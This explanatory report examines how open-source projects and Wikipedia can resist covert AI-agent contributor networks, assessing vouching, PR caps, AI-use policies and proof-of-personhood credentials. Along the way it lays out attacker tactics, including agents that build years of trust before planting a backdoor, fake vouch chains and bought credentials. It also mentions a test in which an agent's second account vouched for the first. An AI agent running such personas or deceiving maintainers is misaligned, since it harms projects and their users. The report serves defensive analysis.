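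A project that uses Vouch keeps a plain text file with one account name per line. A minus sign before a name means the project has denounced that account, and whoever added it can give a reason. When someone opens a pull request, a small program looks up their name. It lets through bots and people who can already change the code, and it can automatically close requests from anyone else who hasn't been vouched for. A project can instead choose to block only denounced accounts.

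To add a newcomer, a member with enough authority replies "vouch" to the newcomer's message, and the software updates the file. At launch, only people with write access to the project could vouch or denounce, according to *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem* (Rudra, 2026). By mid-February, people who sort incoming reports but can't change code could also do so by default, and a project could name its vouchers in a separate file. Being vouched for doesn't give newcomers the right to vouch for others.

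Projects can also read each other's lists. If one project trusts or denounces an account, another can automatically do the same.

Ghostty's contribution rules tell newcomers to open a discussion that briefly explains, in their own words and not an AI's, what they want to change and why. The software closes all their pull requests until a maintainer approves. People who had contributed before Vouch existed have to apply too. Anyone who repeatedly breaks the rules or sends poor work goes on a public list, and bots then close everything they post.

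The bar for newcomers is deliberately low. Rudra quotes Hashimoto as saying that newcomers to Hashimoto's own projects only have to introduce themselves and describe how they would like to help. A maintainer still has to review and merge their code. Other projects can be stricter, since Hashimoto leaves the policy to them and declines to be "the value police for the world", a remark that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Vouch*.

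### What is known about its results

Vouch gained 3,024 stars on GitHub within 11 days, which shows interest, but there is little evidence that projects use it. In mid-February Hashimoto wrote that more projects were adopting Vouch successfully, but he gave no figures. At about the same time, rosslazer, who developed an index of Vouch lists, wrote in *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* that there was very little adoption so far. Members of Plone, a project that makes website software, discussed trying Vouch on their documentation after stevepiercy suggested it in *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*.

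Ghostty's rules still required a vouch in May 2026, a month after Hashimoto (2026) announced in *Ghostty Is Leaving GitHub* that the project would move because of frequent outages. Vouch's ready-made tools are for GitHub, but its list can hold account names from any platform. There seem to be no published figures on how many bad requests Vouch has stopped, how much time it has saved maintainers, or how many honest newcomers gave up when they saw the rule. The evidence that it has worked at Ghostty is mainly Hashimoto's own account.

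### Debian's keys, sponsors and advocates

Debian, a version of Linux made by volunteers, has relied on vouching for decades. Its members can upload software that ends up on very many computers, so it checks newcomers much more thoroughly than Ghostty does. It also checks their identity separately from their skill.

Each Debian developer has a cryptographic key, a secret file used to sign uploads. At key-signing meetings, people show each other identity documents, confirm which key is theirs, and later sign one another's keys. Signing a key confirms that it belongs to the person named on it, but doesn't vouch for that person's code or intentions.

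In the mailing-list exchange that includes Funk's *Many vulnerabilities in GnuPG* (2025), Henrik Ahlgren cited Debian's collection of keys as evidence that people still use such signatures, but added that many cryptography experts now find these meetings ridiculous. Identity checks can also be lax. At a Debian meeting in 2006, the developer Martin Krafft showed an identity card from an unofficial organisation, and many participants accepted it.

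Newcomers to Debian can't upload packages themselves, so they find a sponsor, an existing developer who judges their skill by reviewing the package and then uploads it under the developer's own signature. Newcomers who do this well can get permission to upload particular packages without a sponsor. To become a full developer, an applicant also needs an advocate, a developer who recommends them based on their earlier work. Another member then questions the applicant about Debian's principles and procedures and tests their technical knowledge, and a small team makes the final decision.

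When the pandemic stopped most meetings in 2020, Debian also began to accept endorsements from developers who had worked with a key's holder online. This is fairer to people who can't travel. However, such an endorsement shows only that the same party has used the key throughout, and that party could be an AI agent.

### Sites where members answer for their guests

Lobsters, a link-sharing site for programmers that influenced the design of Vouch, admits people by invitation and publishes a tree showing who invited whom. If moderators ban an account for spam or sockpuppetry, they can use the tree to find the inviter and take away that person's right to invite others. In rare cases they ban the inviter too.

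Hashimoto had used a similar rule during Ghostty's private test period. In *Hello Ghostty Testers!*, Hashimoto (2024) told testers they could vouch for friends but would be responsible for them. Moderators limited how quickly a tester could vouch and could refuse anyone who seemed to be vouching for too many people.

| Who vouches | What they attest | What they lose if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ghostty maintainer using Vouch | Good faith, judged from a short introduction | Reviewing time |
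| Debian developer signing a key | Identity | Some reputation for careful checking |
| Debian sponsor | Skill, as shown in one package | Reputation, since the upload carries the sponsor's signature |
| Debian advocate | Skill and good faith, judged from shared work | Reputation among colleagues |
| Lobsters member sending an invitation | Good faith | Possibly the right to invite, rarely the account |
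| Tester in Ghostty's private test | Good faith of a friend | Possibly the right to vouch |

Of these, only Debian's key signature provides much evidence that two accounts belong to different people. An operator with five agents could legitimately earn each of the other vouches for all five.

### Careless and traded vouches

People vouch too easily when vouching requires nothing of them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, redesigned its members' directory in 2014 so that vouches would show real involvement. In the new version, each member could receive at most six vouches, and anyone vouching had to give a reason. One user wrote in Mozilla's bug tracker that requiring a reason went a long way towards meeting an earlier concern.

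Blinkenshell, a small online community, had similar trouble as it grew. It raised the number of vouches a newcomer needed from two to three, because more people could now give them, and stopped giving vouches to members who had too few themselves (Blinkenshell, 2014). A few months later, it began requiring members to log in and write a short comment when they vouched for someone, to make sure they had thought about it (*More changes to the vouching system*, 2015).

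A written reason is useful mainly after an account turns out to be fake, when investigators can see whether its vouchers had met the person, read their code or only found them polite. It does little to stop fakes from trading vouches, since a chatbot can write a convincing reason in seconds. In AISI's test, the agent's second account gave a plausible reason for trusting the first. Vouch avoids that problem within a project by letting only chosen members vouch, but those members then have to do all the vouching.

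### When trust travels along chains

Letting newcomers invite others helps a community grow faster, but it can also speed up the growth of a fake network inside it. Suppose every member may vouch for one person every six months. An operator who starts with a single agent could have 16 accounts after two years without fooling another real member. If members had to wait a year before their first vouch, the operator would have only five. Invitation trees show who invited whom, so moderators who expose one account can check the others on its branch. To avoid this, a careful operator would get a different real member to invite each agent.

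Vouch prevents chains within a project, but they can reappear when projects read each other's lists. Suppose ten projects each have a 5% chance of wrongly vouching for a certain agent. If each project accepts the others' vouches, the agent has a 40% chance of getting into all ten. Requiring vouches from two projects would reduce this to about 9% if the projects judge independently. They often won't, because the same merged patches may impress maintainers at more than one project.

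Sharing lists also saves work for the operator. Kai Gritun, the agent that sent pull requests to 95 repositories, would have needed 95 introductions if each repository had kept its own list. If all the repositories had shared their lists, one introduction might have been enough.

Rosslazer's index turns Vouch lists into a score for each person. Vouches from projects with many stars count for more, and rosslazer planned to let projects use the scores to approve contributors automatically. A commenter objected that someone could create many projects to raise their own score, and that buying stars would make the problem worse. The commenter suggested a system more like Google's PageRank, but fake projects could manipulate that too unless it started from a few trusted projects. It is safer for a maintainer to choose two or three lists from people they know.

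### How much a shared blocklist could catch

Sharing denouncements is less risky than sharing vouches in one respect, since an error can't let an attacker in. But it may not stop much. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers of 76 projects had marked as AI slop. They came from 1,074 accounts, and the median account had sent just one.

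Even if every project had blocked each account immediately after its first bad request, 1,074 of the requests would still have arrived, so a shared blocklist could have stopped at most 712, or 40%. It would probably stop an even smaller share of requests from covert networks, because their members try not to send anything a maintainer would denounce, and an operator can replace any account that is denounced.

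An honest person can't replace their account so easily. Someone who has used one name for ten years, perhaps on job applications, would lose a lot if a maintainer wrongly put that name on a public list of bad actors. Maintainers do misjudge people, as one did over the University of Minnesota's poor but sincere patches. A guide to Ghostty's rules says denouncement is for bad actors, not learners, and Hashimoto has said people who apologise sensibly can have another chance. But if other projects have copied the entry, they may keep it after Ghostty removes it.

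A project can limit the damage by treating another project's denouncement as a reason to review an account, not to close its requests. It also helps to record the evidence, remove old entries, and let someone other than the accuser hear appeals.

### Stolen and transferred accounts

A vouch applies to whoever controls the account. If a criminal steals a trusted member's password, Vouch's software will let the criminal's pull requests through, and the criminal can vouch for others if the member could. An owner can also hand over an account willingly. AISI's agents passed one account between several runs, so an agent could take over an account months after its owner introduced themselves honestly.

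A smaller problem is that Vouch's list identifies accounts by username. GitHub users can change their usernames, and someone else can then claim the old one and inherit the vouch. Recording the permanent number that GitHub gives each account would prevent this. Raskin and colleagues used these numbers to count authors in their study.

Debian's keys offer better protection, because a thief who steals a website password still can't sign an upload. They don't help if the thief also gets the key, or if its owner gives it away.

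### Testing stricter vouches against a two-year agent

An agent whose operator wants to publish one malicious release could first spend two years fixing bugs competently. It would pass Ghostty's test on its first day, and after two years it would have plenty of evidence to show a Debian-style sponsor or advocate.

**Limiting the scope of each vouch** helps because an AI agent would need a new one for each extra power. Debian, for example, lets some contributors upload only certain packages. Jia Tan gained several powers over xz, from commit access to control of its website. Separate approvals would have given people more chances to ask why one contributor needed them all, but the same tired maintainer would have given every approval unless somebody outside the project had taken part.

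**Expiry** would do little to stop this agent, which is active every week and can easily renew. It would work better against sleeper accounts and stolen old accounts. Vouch's file has no field for an expiry date, so a project would have to add its own. Honest volunteers who take a year off to look after a child would have to apply again, though a quick renewal by someone who remembers them would make that bearable.

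**Limiting each member to a few vouches** slows the growth of a network of fake contributors and makes members choose more carefully. It does not stop a single AI agent that has earned its vouch. A member with only two vouches might well give one to the most productive newcomer, which could be the agent.

**Shared liability** discourages carelessness, but a member who vouches for someone after seeing two years of their good work has not been careless. Before releasing Vouch, Hashimoto planned to block a misbehaving newcomer along with the person who had vouched for them and everyone else that person had invited. An operator could exploit such a rule by getting a respected member to vouch for an agent and then making the agent misbehave, so that the project punishes the member and dozens of innocent people. Harsh penalties also give members a reason to stay silent when they begin to suspect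 someone they vouched for. Suspending the right to vouch for a few months, and waiving even that for members who report their own mistakes, would avoid most of these problems.

**Meeting in person** is the hardest rule for the agent to satisfy, because the operator has to send a human. At a key-signing meeting, unlike at separate meetings, everyone is in one room, so nobody can attend as two people. Douceur wanted entry tests to happen simultaneously for the same reason.

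A serious operator could still afford the extra cost. If 20 personas each needed a different person to attend one event, at an assumed $500 a trip, the earlier two-year budget would rise from $27,720 to $37,720. The bigger obstacle is that 20 people would know about the deception, and any of them could reveal it. An operator with a single agent needs only one such person, who can attend the meeting, collect the signatures and give the key to the agent. In-person vouching is therefore much better at limiting the size of a network than at proving that a particular member is honest.

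A live conversation is an alternative that takes less effort. Third Bit's *Welcoming Newcomers* suggests having new contributors talk a maintainer through their changes in real time, because personal attention encourages people to stay, but warns that this is a significant burden on maintainers. The conversation would also expose people who don't understand the code they submitted. It would work less well against a capable agent, which can explain its code well, and software that imitates voices and faces will probably make a video call less convincing.

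### People without contacts

Open source has been unusual in letting people show what they can do before anyone knows them. A teenager in a small town can fix a bug in a famous program without a degree, an employer or a friend in the project. Vouching reverses the order: people must be trusted before they can show their work. Those with few other ways in are the most likely to lose out, including beginners, people who don't write English confidently, and people who need to stay anonymous. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes how high barriers excluded people in the past, and how communities grew when pull requests made contributing easier.

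Maintainers would also find it hard to notice the loss, because they can count the bad requests that a vouching rule blocks but not the good ones that discouraged people never write. Worse, the rule may favour agents over these people. An agent can send a pleasant introduction to every project it finds, even if most ignore it, while a nervous student may try only once. Ghostty's ban on AI-written requests adds to this imbalance, because an honest student with poor English might obey it while a dishonest operator would not.

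Defenders of Vouch can answer that newcomers to Ghostty don't need contacts. A stranger can ask for a vouch in a few sentences, and many projects already wanted newcomers to discuss an idea before writing code. The realistic alternative to vouching may also be less open than the old system. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that Ladybird, a web browser project, no longer accepts pull requests from outsiders, while Ghostty accepts them with conditions. Open entry also does little for newcomers if maintainers are too busy to read their work.

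This answer is persuasive for Vouch as Ghostty uses it because a vouch is so easy to get, but that also lets an agent get one. Every change that would make vouches harder for agents to earn, especially requiring people to meet, would strengthen the objection.

Projects can reduce the conflict by requiring stronger vouches as contributors seek more access. A short introduction is enough for someone who wants to open a pull request, since a maintainer will review it anyway. A project could require vouches from two members who have met the person only when that person wants to publish releases or approve other people's code. By then an honest newcomer has usually had months to get to know people. Those who still can't travel or don't want to reveal who they are could keep contributing through a sponsor who reviews and publishes their work, as Debian's newcomers do.

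## What do limits on newcomers and rules on AI use achieve?

Limits on newcomers and rules on AI use can save reviewers a lot of time, but they barely slow an operator who is willing to wait and lie. Most projects that adopted them in 2026 did so to reduce careless AI-written submissions, not to stop covert networks. Much of the burden falls on honest newcomers, as economic theory predicted in 1999.

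### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) examines what happens when anyone can escape a bad reputation by choosing a new name. In its model, members of a large community meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains one point. A member who cheats a cooperator gains two points, and the victim loses one. If both cheat, neither gains anything.

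When names are permanent, members can see who cheated last time and punish them, so everyone can safely cooperate. If members can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Established members can discourage this by treating all newcomers badly for a while, which Friedman and Resnick call making them "pay their dues". Suppose established members cheat every newcomer once. Someone who cheats and then changes names gains one extra point, but gets minus one instead of one at the next meeting, a loss of two. Anyone who is likely to stay is therefore better off not cheating. Honest newcomers lose the same two points, though they did nothing wrong.

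Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable set of habits can achieve much more cooperation than this in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Members could instead trust all newcomers and stop cooperating with everybody as soon as anyone cheats, but then one malicious member or one typing mistake could end all cooperation. They also describe a real online support group for parents of premature babies, where someone who claimed to be 15 deceived the roughly 400 members for months. The group then started checking that members were parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

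Dues deter cheats only if the burden of meeting them outweighs the gain from cheating. Agents have made that burden much lighter, and the gain can be far larger than in the model. Jia Tan's two years of useful work led to a chance to plant a backdoor in software used around the world, and no project could ask newcomers for enough unpaid work to outweigh a gain that large.

### GitHub's limits

GitHub used to offer projects only temporary limits on outsiders. In February 2026, GitHub's *New release* announced that projects could switch off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people the project has already given access. On 17 June, GitHub's *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026) announced a cap on how many requests an outsider can have open in a project at once. Anyone who reaches the cap has to close a request or get it merged before opening another.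 Drafts don't count, and projects can exempt people they trust. On 6 August, GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) announced that an organisation can apply the cap to all its projects together.

GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains the reasoning behind these limits. Opening a pull request now takes seconds, but reviewing one still takes a person about as long as ever. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million by mid-2026. A cap makes contributors choose which of their changes most deserve a review. Requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's cap.

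According to the same post, GitHub also planned to cap issues (bug reports and suggestions) and to let projects accept them only from collaborators. It planned to automatically exempt people from the caps if they had an older account, an earlier merge in the project or membership of its organisation.

Maintainers quoted in the post like the cap. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, a project that makes AI agents, said the cap had made the team want to review pull requests again. But GitHub chose these endorsements to promote its own feature and gives no figures for review time before and after the cap.

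### What 200 accounts can do under a cap

In August, developers of the mapping program GRASS discussed using GitHub's new limit on open pull requests per user. Karlovská (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, suggested a cap of two or three. With a cap of two, a careless student who would have opened 30 requests can have only two open at a time, but an operator with 200 accounts can still have 400. At 15 minutes each, those would take 100 hours to review.

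Operators do run accounts on roughly that scale. Researchers at Hexastrike traced 109 malicious repositories to 103 GitHub accounts in April 2026, according to the blog post *OpenSourceShit Part 3*.

The cap counts only open requests, so an account can open a new one each time a request is rejected. In the slop study by Raskin and colleagues, requests that maintainers closed without merging stayed open for an average of 3.25 days. If the 200 accounts replaced closed requests at that pace, they could send about 120 requests a day.

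A minimum account age only delays a patient operator. If the minimum is 90 days, someone who opens 200 accounts on 1 March can use them all on 30 May. The rule is more useful against an operator whose accounts keep getting banned, because that operator must keep replacements ageing. Replacing one account a day requires 90 others ageing at any time, which would cost $900 a month at the earlier estimate of $10 a month for each account's address and device.

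| Rule | Operator with 200 accounts | Operator with five careful accounts | Honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two open requests each | Can hold 400 open | Barely notices | Barely notices, unless they have several fixes ready |
| Account at least 90 days old | Waits 90 days once | Waits 90 days once | Waits 90 days, and may lose interest |
| Cap lifted after one merge in the project | Needs 200 merges, which people would notice | Needs five small fixes | Needs one small fix |
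| Collaborators only | Needs the project to admit 200 strangers | Has to earn trust some other way | Has to earn trust some other way |

The five careful accounts are closer to what a covert network would use. Each could send one good patch a month and never come near a cap. Caps also apply separately to each project, so a cap of two would hardly have affected Kai Gritun, which sent most projects only one request. GitHub acknowledges that a cap in one project doesn't stop someone from sending requests to hundreds, and says it is exploring controls that work across projects.

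Caps can help a little if someone steals a trusted account. In a reply to Karlovská, Choinière (2026) recommended leaving the list of exempt people empty at first, so that the cap would also restrain a regular contributor's hijacked account. The cap would stop a thief from sending 50 requests, but the thief could still hide something malicious in a single request.

### How curl's flood of bad reports ended

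curl is a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. It used to pay between $500 and $10,000 for each report of a real security flaw. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, describes a talk by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, about what AI did to that scheme. About one report in six had once been correct, but the share had fallen to one in 20 or 30. A convincing report from May 2025 described a flaw in a function that curl didn't have, complete with faked output from a debugging tool.

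Such reports take a long time to rule out. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation said some projects were receiving hundreds at once, up from two or three a week. He suggested that each could take two to eight hours, so 100 reports could fill five to 20 working weeks.

Stenberg tried milder measures before ending the payments. A form that made reporters declare any use of AI worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning people failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), the payments stopped on 31 January.

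In late February, Stenberg reported in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the flood had largely stopped. It was hard to tell why, because curl had also changed the website where it accepted reports. On 1 March, curl moved back to the old site, still without payments. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reported about twice as many submissions as in 2025. Nearly all showed signs of AI use, but most were now very good, and 15% to 16% described real security flaws.

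Ending the payments probably removed some people's reason to send junk. But developers from more than 25 other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same change, which suggests that better AI tools explain much of it. The improvement also didn't reduce the work. If curl had received 100 reports in some period of 2025, including four real flaws, it would have received about 200 in the same period of 2026, including 30 real flaws. The other reports would have grown from 96 to 170, though more of them now pointed to ordinary bugs worth fixing.

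One reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging reporters $10 per report and paying them $20 for each real flaw. At curl's old success rate of one in six, the average reporter would have lost $6.67 per report. An operator whose agents were right more than half the time would have made a profit and built a good reputation. Friedman and Resnick also considered entry fees, which let a community trust newcomers immediately but exclude people who gain little from taking part.

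### What maintainers flag as AI slop

Raskin and colleagues found the 1,786 pull requests in their study by searching 10,000 popular GitHub projects for labels and titles containing terms such as "slop" or "AI spam". Only 76 projects had any, and two of those projects contained 42% of them. The monthly number rose from a handful in mid-2025 to 342 in May 2026 and stayed near that level until the data ended in July.

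Maintainers merged 11 of these requests, or 0.6%. In a study from before AI coding tools, maintainers merged about 85% of ordinary requests. The sample contains only requests that a maintainer had already singled out, so the 0.6% doesn't measure how often AI-written code succeeds. The sample would exclude an agent's patch that looked normal and was merged.

The team also read the discussions to find out why maintainers had rejected the requests. The maintainers gave no reason in 439 cases. They cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141 cases, changes that made no sense in 122, and the author's profile in 82, for example because a new account had opened several requests in quick succession. In 117 cases, they thought the request looked AI-written.

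Maintainers suspected malicious code in only three of the requests. There may have been little to find, but people clearing out obvious junk also aren't looking for a well-hidden backdoor. A covert network's patches would rarely be among the junk, since they would pass the tests, follow the rules and fix real problems.

A Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers suggests that the problem is more widespread than the labels show. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of incoming requests were low quality or AI-generated, rising to close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). These estimates are impressions, and they include good AI-written work. Raskin and colleagues, however, call their own count a lower bound, because many projects close bad requests without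 using the word "slop".

### Projects' rules on AI

Most projects that have written rules on AI allow it. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examined 281 policies, 245 of them from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and the rest from other well-known projects and organisations. About 83% permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 15% banned it. Two-thirds expected close human involvement, such as testing the code and being able to explain it, and 49% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

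Projects were stricter about AI-written comments and discussion, which about 28% of the policies banned and 14% allowed. Some policies allowed people to use AI tools but banned agents that work without supervision.

The rules are new and still changing. In a separate sample of 92 policy files, 84 dated from 2026, and about half of the 92 had already changed at least once. The Linux kernel dropped its requirement to name the AI model because developers didn't want to give software companies free advertising, yet about a month later Zorz was still recommending the old rule as a standard. Projects' rules also conflict, so an honest contributor can easily break one project's rule by following another's. Kafka, a data-processing project, wants contributors to credit AI tools in their commits, while Requests, a Python library, tells them to remove such credits.

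A few policies address agents directly. The policy for llama.cpp, a program for running language models, tells unsupervised agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. Such instructions may work on an agent whose operator hasn't thought about the matter. In AISI's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, an explicit instruction not to attack stopped the agent in most samples. But an operator who wants to deceive a project can hide the instruction from the agent.

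### What disclosure does when the operator lies

A disclosure rule mostly collects information from people willing to give it. In the slop study, contributors disclosed AI use from the start in 13.9% of the requests, and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. The contributors behind the other 84.5% weren't all dishonest, because some projects didn't require disclosure and maintainers may have been wrong about some requests. In the Linux Foundation survey, only about one in five contributors said they never mention AI. Respondents may be more open than people who send slop, or may overstate how open they are.

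A rule requiring contributors to disclose AI use can even help those who hide it. Suppose a maintainer has 40 hours to review 100 AI-written requests, 80 from honest people who disclose it and 20 from a covert network that doesn't. Without disclosure, each request gets 24 minutes. If the maintainer spends twice as long on each disclosed request as on each of the others, the network's requests get only about 13 minutes each. A request that doesn't disclose AI use should therefore never get a lighter review for that reason.

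Disclosure rules also don't stop one operator from running five accounts that all truthfully declare their AI use but hide who controls them. The 43% of policies that hold a human contributor responsible come closer to addressing this problem, but if a project never checks who that human is, the operator can name a different invented person for each account.

The rules have some use against liars. If a maintainer discovers an undisclosed agent, they can remove it for the lie alone, without proving what its operator wanted. The JavaScript project Deno goes further and rejects requests on suspicion of undisclosed AI use. That is easier to enforce but harsher on honest people, especially those whose English resembles a chatbot's.

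### Wikipedia's ban and its declared bots

Wikipedia's rules on AI are stricter than those of most software projects. On 20 March 2026, its English-language editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite article content, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The previous guideline had banned only using them to write new articles from scratch. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors. Editors may still use a model to suggest basic corrections to their own writing and to translate articles from other languages, under two exceptions reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

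The ban lets editors deal with AI-written text without first showing that the author meant harm, but it is hard to enforce by reading alone. heise's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* notes that the guideline warns against rejecting text just because it sounds like AI, since some people write that way. Editors are supposed to consider whether the text follows Wikipedia's content policies and what else the author has recently done. Accurate, well-sourced text from a careful agent would probably pass both checks, and an operator who was challenged could claim to have used AI only for corrections.

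Wikipedia's older approval system for bots is better for finding out who is responsible, because the owner has to link the bot's account to their own. That link would have given editors more information than the name TomWikiAssist supplied, although it wouldn't have proved who ran the owner's account.

Requiring approval gives honest operators a legitimate way to use agents and makes unapproved agents easier to block once editors find them. But an operator who wants extra votes gains nothing by applying, because a declared bot doesn't count as another independent editor. Even large companies might not apply, as the case of OpenAI's agents showed.

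### Rested reviewers and missing newcomers

Chiang's distinction between volume and trust fits this evidence well, since caps and bans on slop do little about accounts that projects already trust. Defenders of limits can reply that exhausted people make bad decisions about trust, so protecting their time also improves security. That is plausible for curl, where a real flaw could have gone unnoticed among 30 false reports.

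The case for limits is less convincing for xz. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, had too little help. A cap on pull requests would have changed nothing, and a rule that kept strangers out might have left him even more dependent on the one already involved in the project. Limits that discourage ordinary newcomers could create more projects like his, where one tired maintainer has few people to share the work and an AI agent that never loses interest would look like an ideal successor.

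Some evidence suggests that newcomers were already having a harder time before GitHub's new limits. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied more than two million pull requests and issues in 294 projects. They used data from 2023 and 2024 to predict what 2025 would have looked like if nothing had changed, then compared that with what happened. People who contributed to a project only once sent about 6% more pull requests than predicted, but the share that maintainers merged was 18% lower. Their figures imply a merge rate of about 41% instead of the predicted 50%. As a result, roughly 13% fewer one-time contributions were merged than expected. The merge rate for repeat contributors fell by only about 3%.

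The comparison can't show why this happened. One-time contributors may have sent worse code, or maintainers may have become less patient with strangers. There was also no control group of projects without AI. Some of the accounts that Afroz and colleagues collected do describe projects becoming less open. Mentors wrote that they had stopped assigning tasks to newcomers, or had blocked contributors for the first time in ten years. One mentor missed seeing the mistakes beginners used to make, because they showed what a person had misunderstood and how to help.

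AI may also help some people start contributing. Most maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey agreed that it makes contributing easier for newcomers, but those who said newcomers now need more mentoring outnumbered those who said they need less. That mentoring takes time from the people who also review low-quality AI submissions.

Afroz and colleagues asked 229 practitioners which responses they would probably adopt. The most popular were stricter automatic tests (73%) and closing requests without review if they show obvious warning signs (71%). About 58% would use signals such as account age to decide which requests need extra scrutiny, and 39% would require a verified identity or an endorsement from a trusted member. The popular options take little effort from overworked volunteers, but Afroz and colleagues worry that projects will keep such defences in place until too few newcomers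 arrive to replace those who leave.

A project can check for this by counting how many people get their first change merged each month, and how many of them return, before and after it introduces a limit. If either number falls, the project could raise the limit or reserve some simple tasks, each with a mentor, for people who want to learn. Agents could apply for those tasks too, but they would have to get through a conversation with someone who is paying attention.

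## Would proof of personhood solve the problem?

Proof of personhood is evidence that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account of that kind. Requiring it would limit how many accounts one operator could run, but it wouldn't keep AI agents out, because real people can lend or sell agents their proof. It would help most in large votes and in stopping banned people from returning, and least against an operator who needs only one trusted account.

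*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general design for proof of personhood. One danger it considers is AI agents that create many false personas to infiltrate open-source communities. A government, charity or company could issue the credentials, and the paper doesn't favour any of them.

### How a personhood credential works

Suppose Alice wants a credential so that she can take part in votes on Wikipedia.

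1. **Enrolment.** An issuer checks that Alice is a real person and hasn't had a credential from it before. Her phone creates two linked numbers, a private key that stays on the phone and a public key that the issuer adds to its list of valid keys. If Alice used her passport, the issuer notes that someone has enrolled with that passport, but it needn't note which key she received.
2. **Proof.** When Wikipedia asks for the credential, Alice's phone proves that it holds the private key for one of the public keys on the list, without revealing which. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
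3. **Pseudonym.** The phone combines Alice's secret with the name of the site to produce a number called a nullifier. It is the same every time she uses Wikipedia, so Wikipedia can tell whether her credential already has an account there. On GitHub she gets a different number, and the two sites can't match them even if they work with the issuer.
4. **Renewal.** The credential expires, or the issuer periodically checks that Alice still has it, which limits how long a stolen or sold credential is useful.

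The pseudonym also makes bans last. Today, a banned operator can return by opening a new account. With the pseudonym, if Wikipedia bans Alice and she opens another account, her phone can only produce the same number again.

Lost phones are a weak point. If the issuer gives Alice a new key, her numbers change and her old bans no longer apply. If it refuses, an honest person who loses a phone also loses access. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that easy replacement would weaken the limit of one credential per person.

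### Government documents and digital wallets

Governments already try to give each person one identity, so an issuer can build on their work by checking government documents. Comparing a photographed passport with a selfie is a weak check, because AI can fake both. Payments Industry Intelligence's *The dark web’s discount identity market for bank biometrics* reports that criminals can buy an ID scan and a matching selfie for the price of a takeaway meal. A passport with a chip is much harder to fake, because the chip holds data that the government has signed.

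EU countries must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) examines whether websites could use these wallets to check that a user is a real person. The law requires each country to issue identity data that is unique to one person. However, only registered organisations may query a wallet, and a credential shown in the ordinary way can let different sites recognise the same person.

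Porcelli proposes that one registered organisation query the wallet and then sign a fixed number of digital tokens without seeing them. A site can verify the signature, but the organisation can't recognise the tokens later, even if a site shows it one. This works for letting people read a page, but less well for a community like Wikipedia, because each token is a new random value and the site can't recognise a returning editor. Porcelli says comments, edits and votes would need a lasting pseudonym for each site.

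The wallets can't yet enforce one such pseudonym per person. They can create a separate pseudonym for each organisation, but a user can delete it and get another. For now, a person could therefore still open several accounts in a community that allowed only one per pseudonym.

### Iris scans

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's eyes with a device called the Orb. According to World's own description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb turns images of the eyes into a code and checks that no earlier user has the same one. It then sends the encrypted images to the user's phone and deletes its own copy.

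World is the largest of these schemes. It counted 6 million people in July 2024 and about 18 million in 2026, or roughly one in 450 people worldwide. People in more than 150 countries can download its identity app, but they must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*.

People began selling World credentials before the project had fully launched. In May 2023, a Chinese news site reported that buyers in China were paying as little as $30 for iris scans taken in Cambodia and Africa. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* noted that the report didn't establish whether the scans were genuine or had worked. According to The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023), World admitted to "a few hundred instances" of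 a related fraud, in which people enrolled for a reward and the credential went to someone else's app.

World changed its enrolment process and let people reclaim a credential by being scanned again. This makes buying a credential riskier, because the seller can take it back. But a seller who has no use for the credential has little reason to return to an Orb, and World said its precautions could not fully prevent collusion.

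### Meetings and social graphs

A pseudonym party is a set of meetings held at the same time in different places, so that nobody can attend two. Everyone present receives one credential. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) describes two cryptocurrencies, PopCoin and Encointer, that admit people at physical gatherings. These schemes need no passports or scanners, but people have to turn up at a fixed time.

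Idena, another cryptocurrency network, moved the idea online by having everyone take a test at the same time. This made it hard for one person to take several tests, but it didn't stop anyone from paying others to take them. Porcelli cites research that found 23 parties controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts by May 2022. Most of the hidden groups belonged to "puppeteers", who at best paid participants for access to their keys. Idena had only several thousand members around then.

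BrightID and similar schemes use a social graph, in which existing members confirm that they know a newcomer. Adler and colleagues consider this good evidence that someone exists but poor evidence that they have enrolled only once. A person who belongs to a chess club and a choir could get a credential through each.

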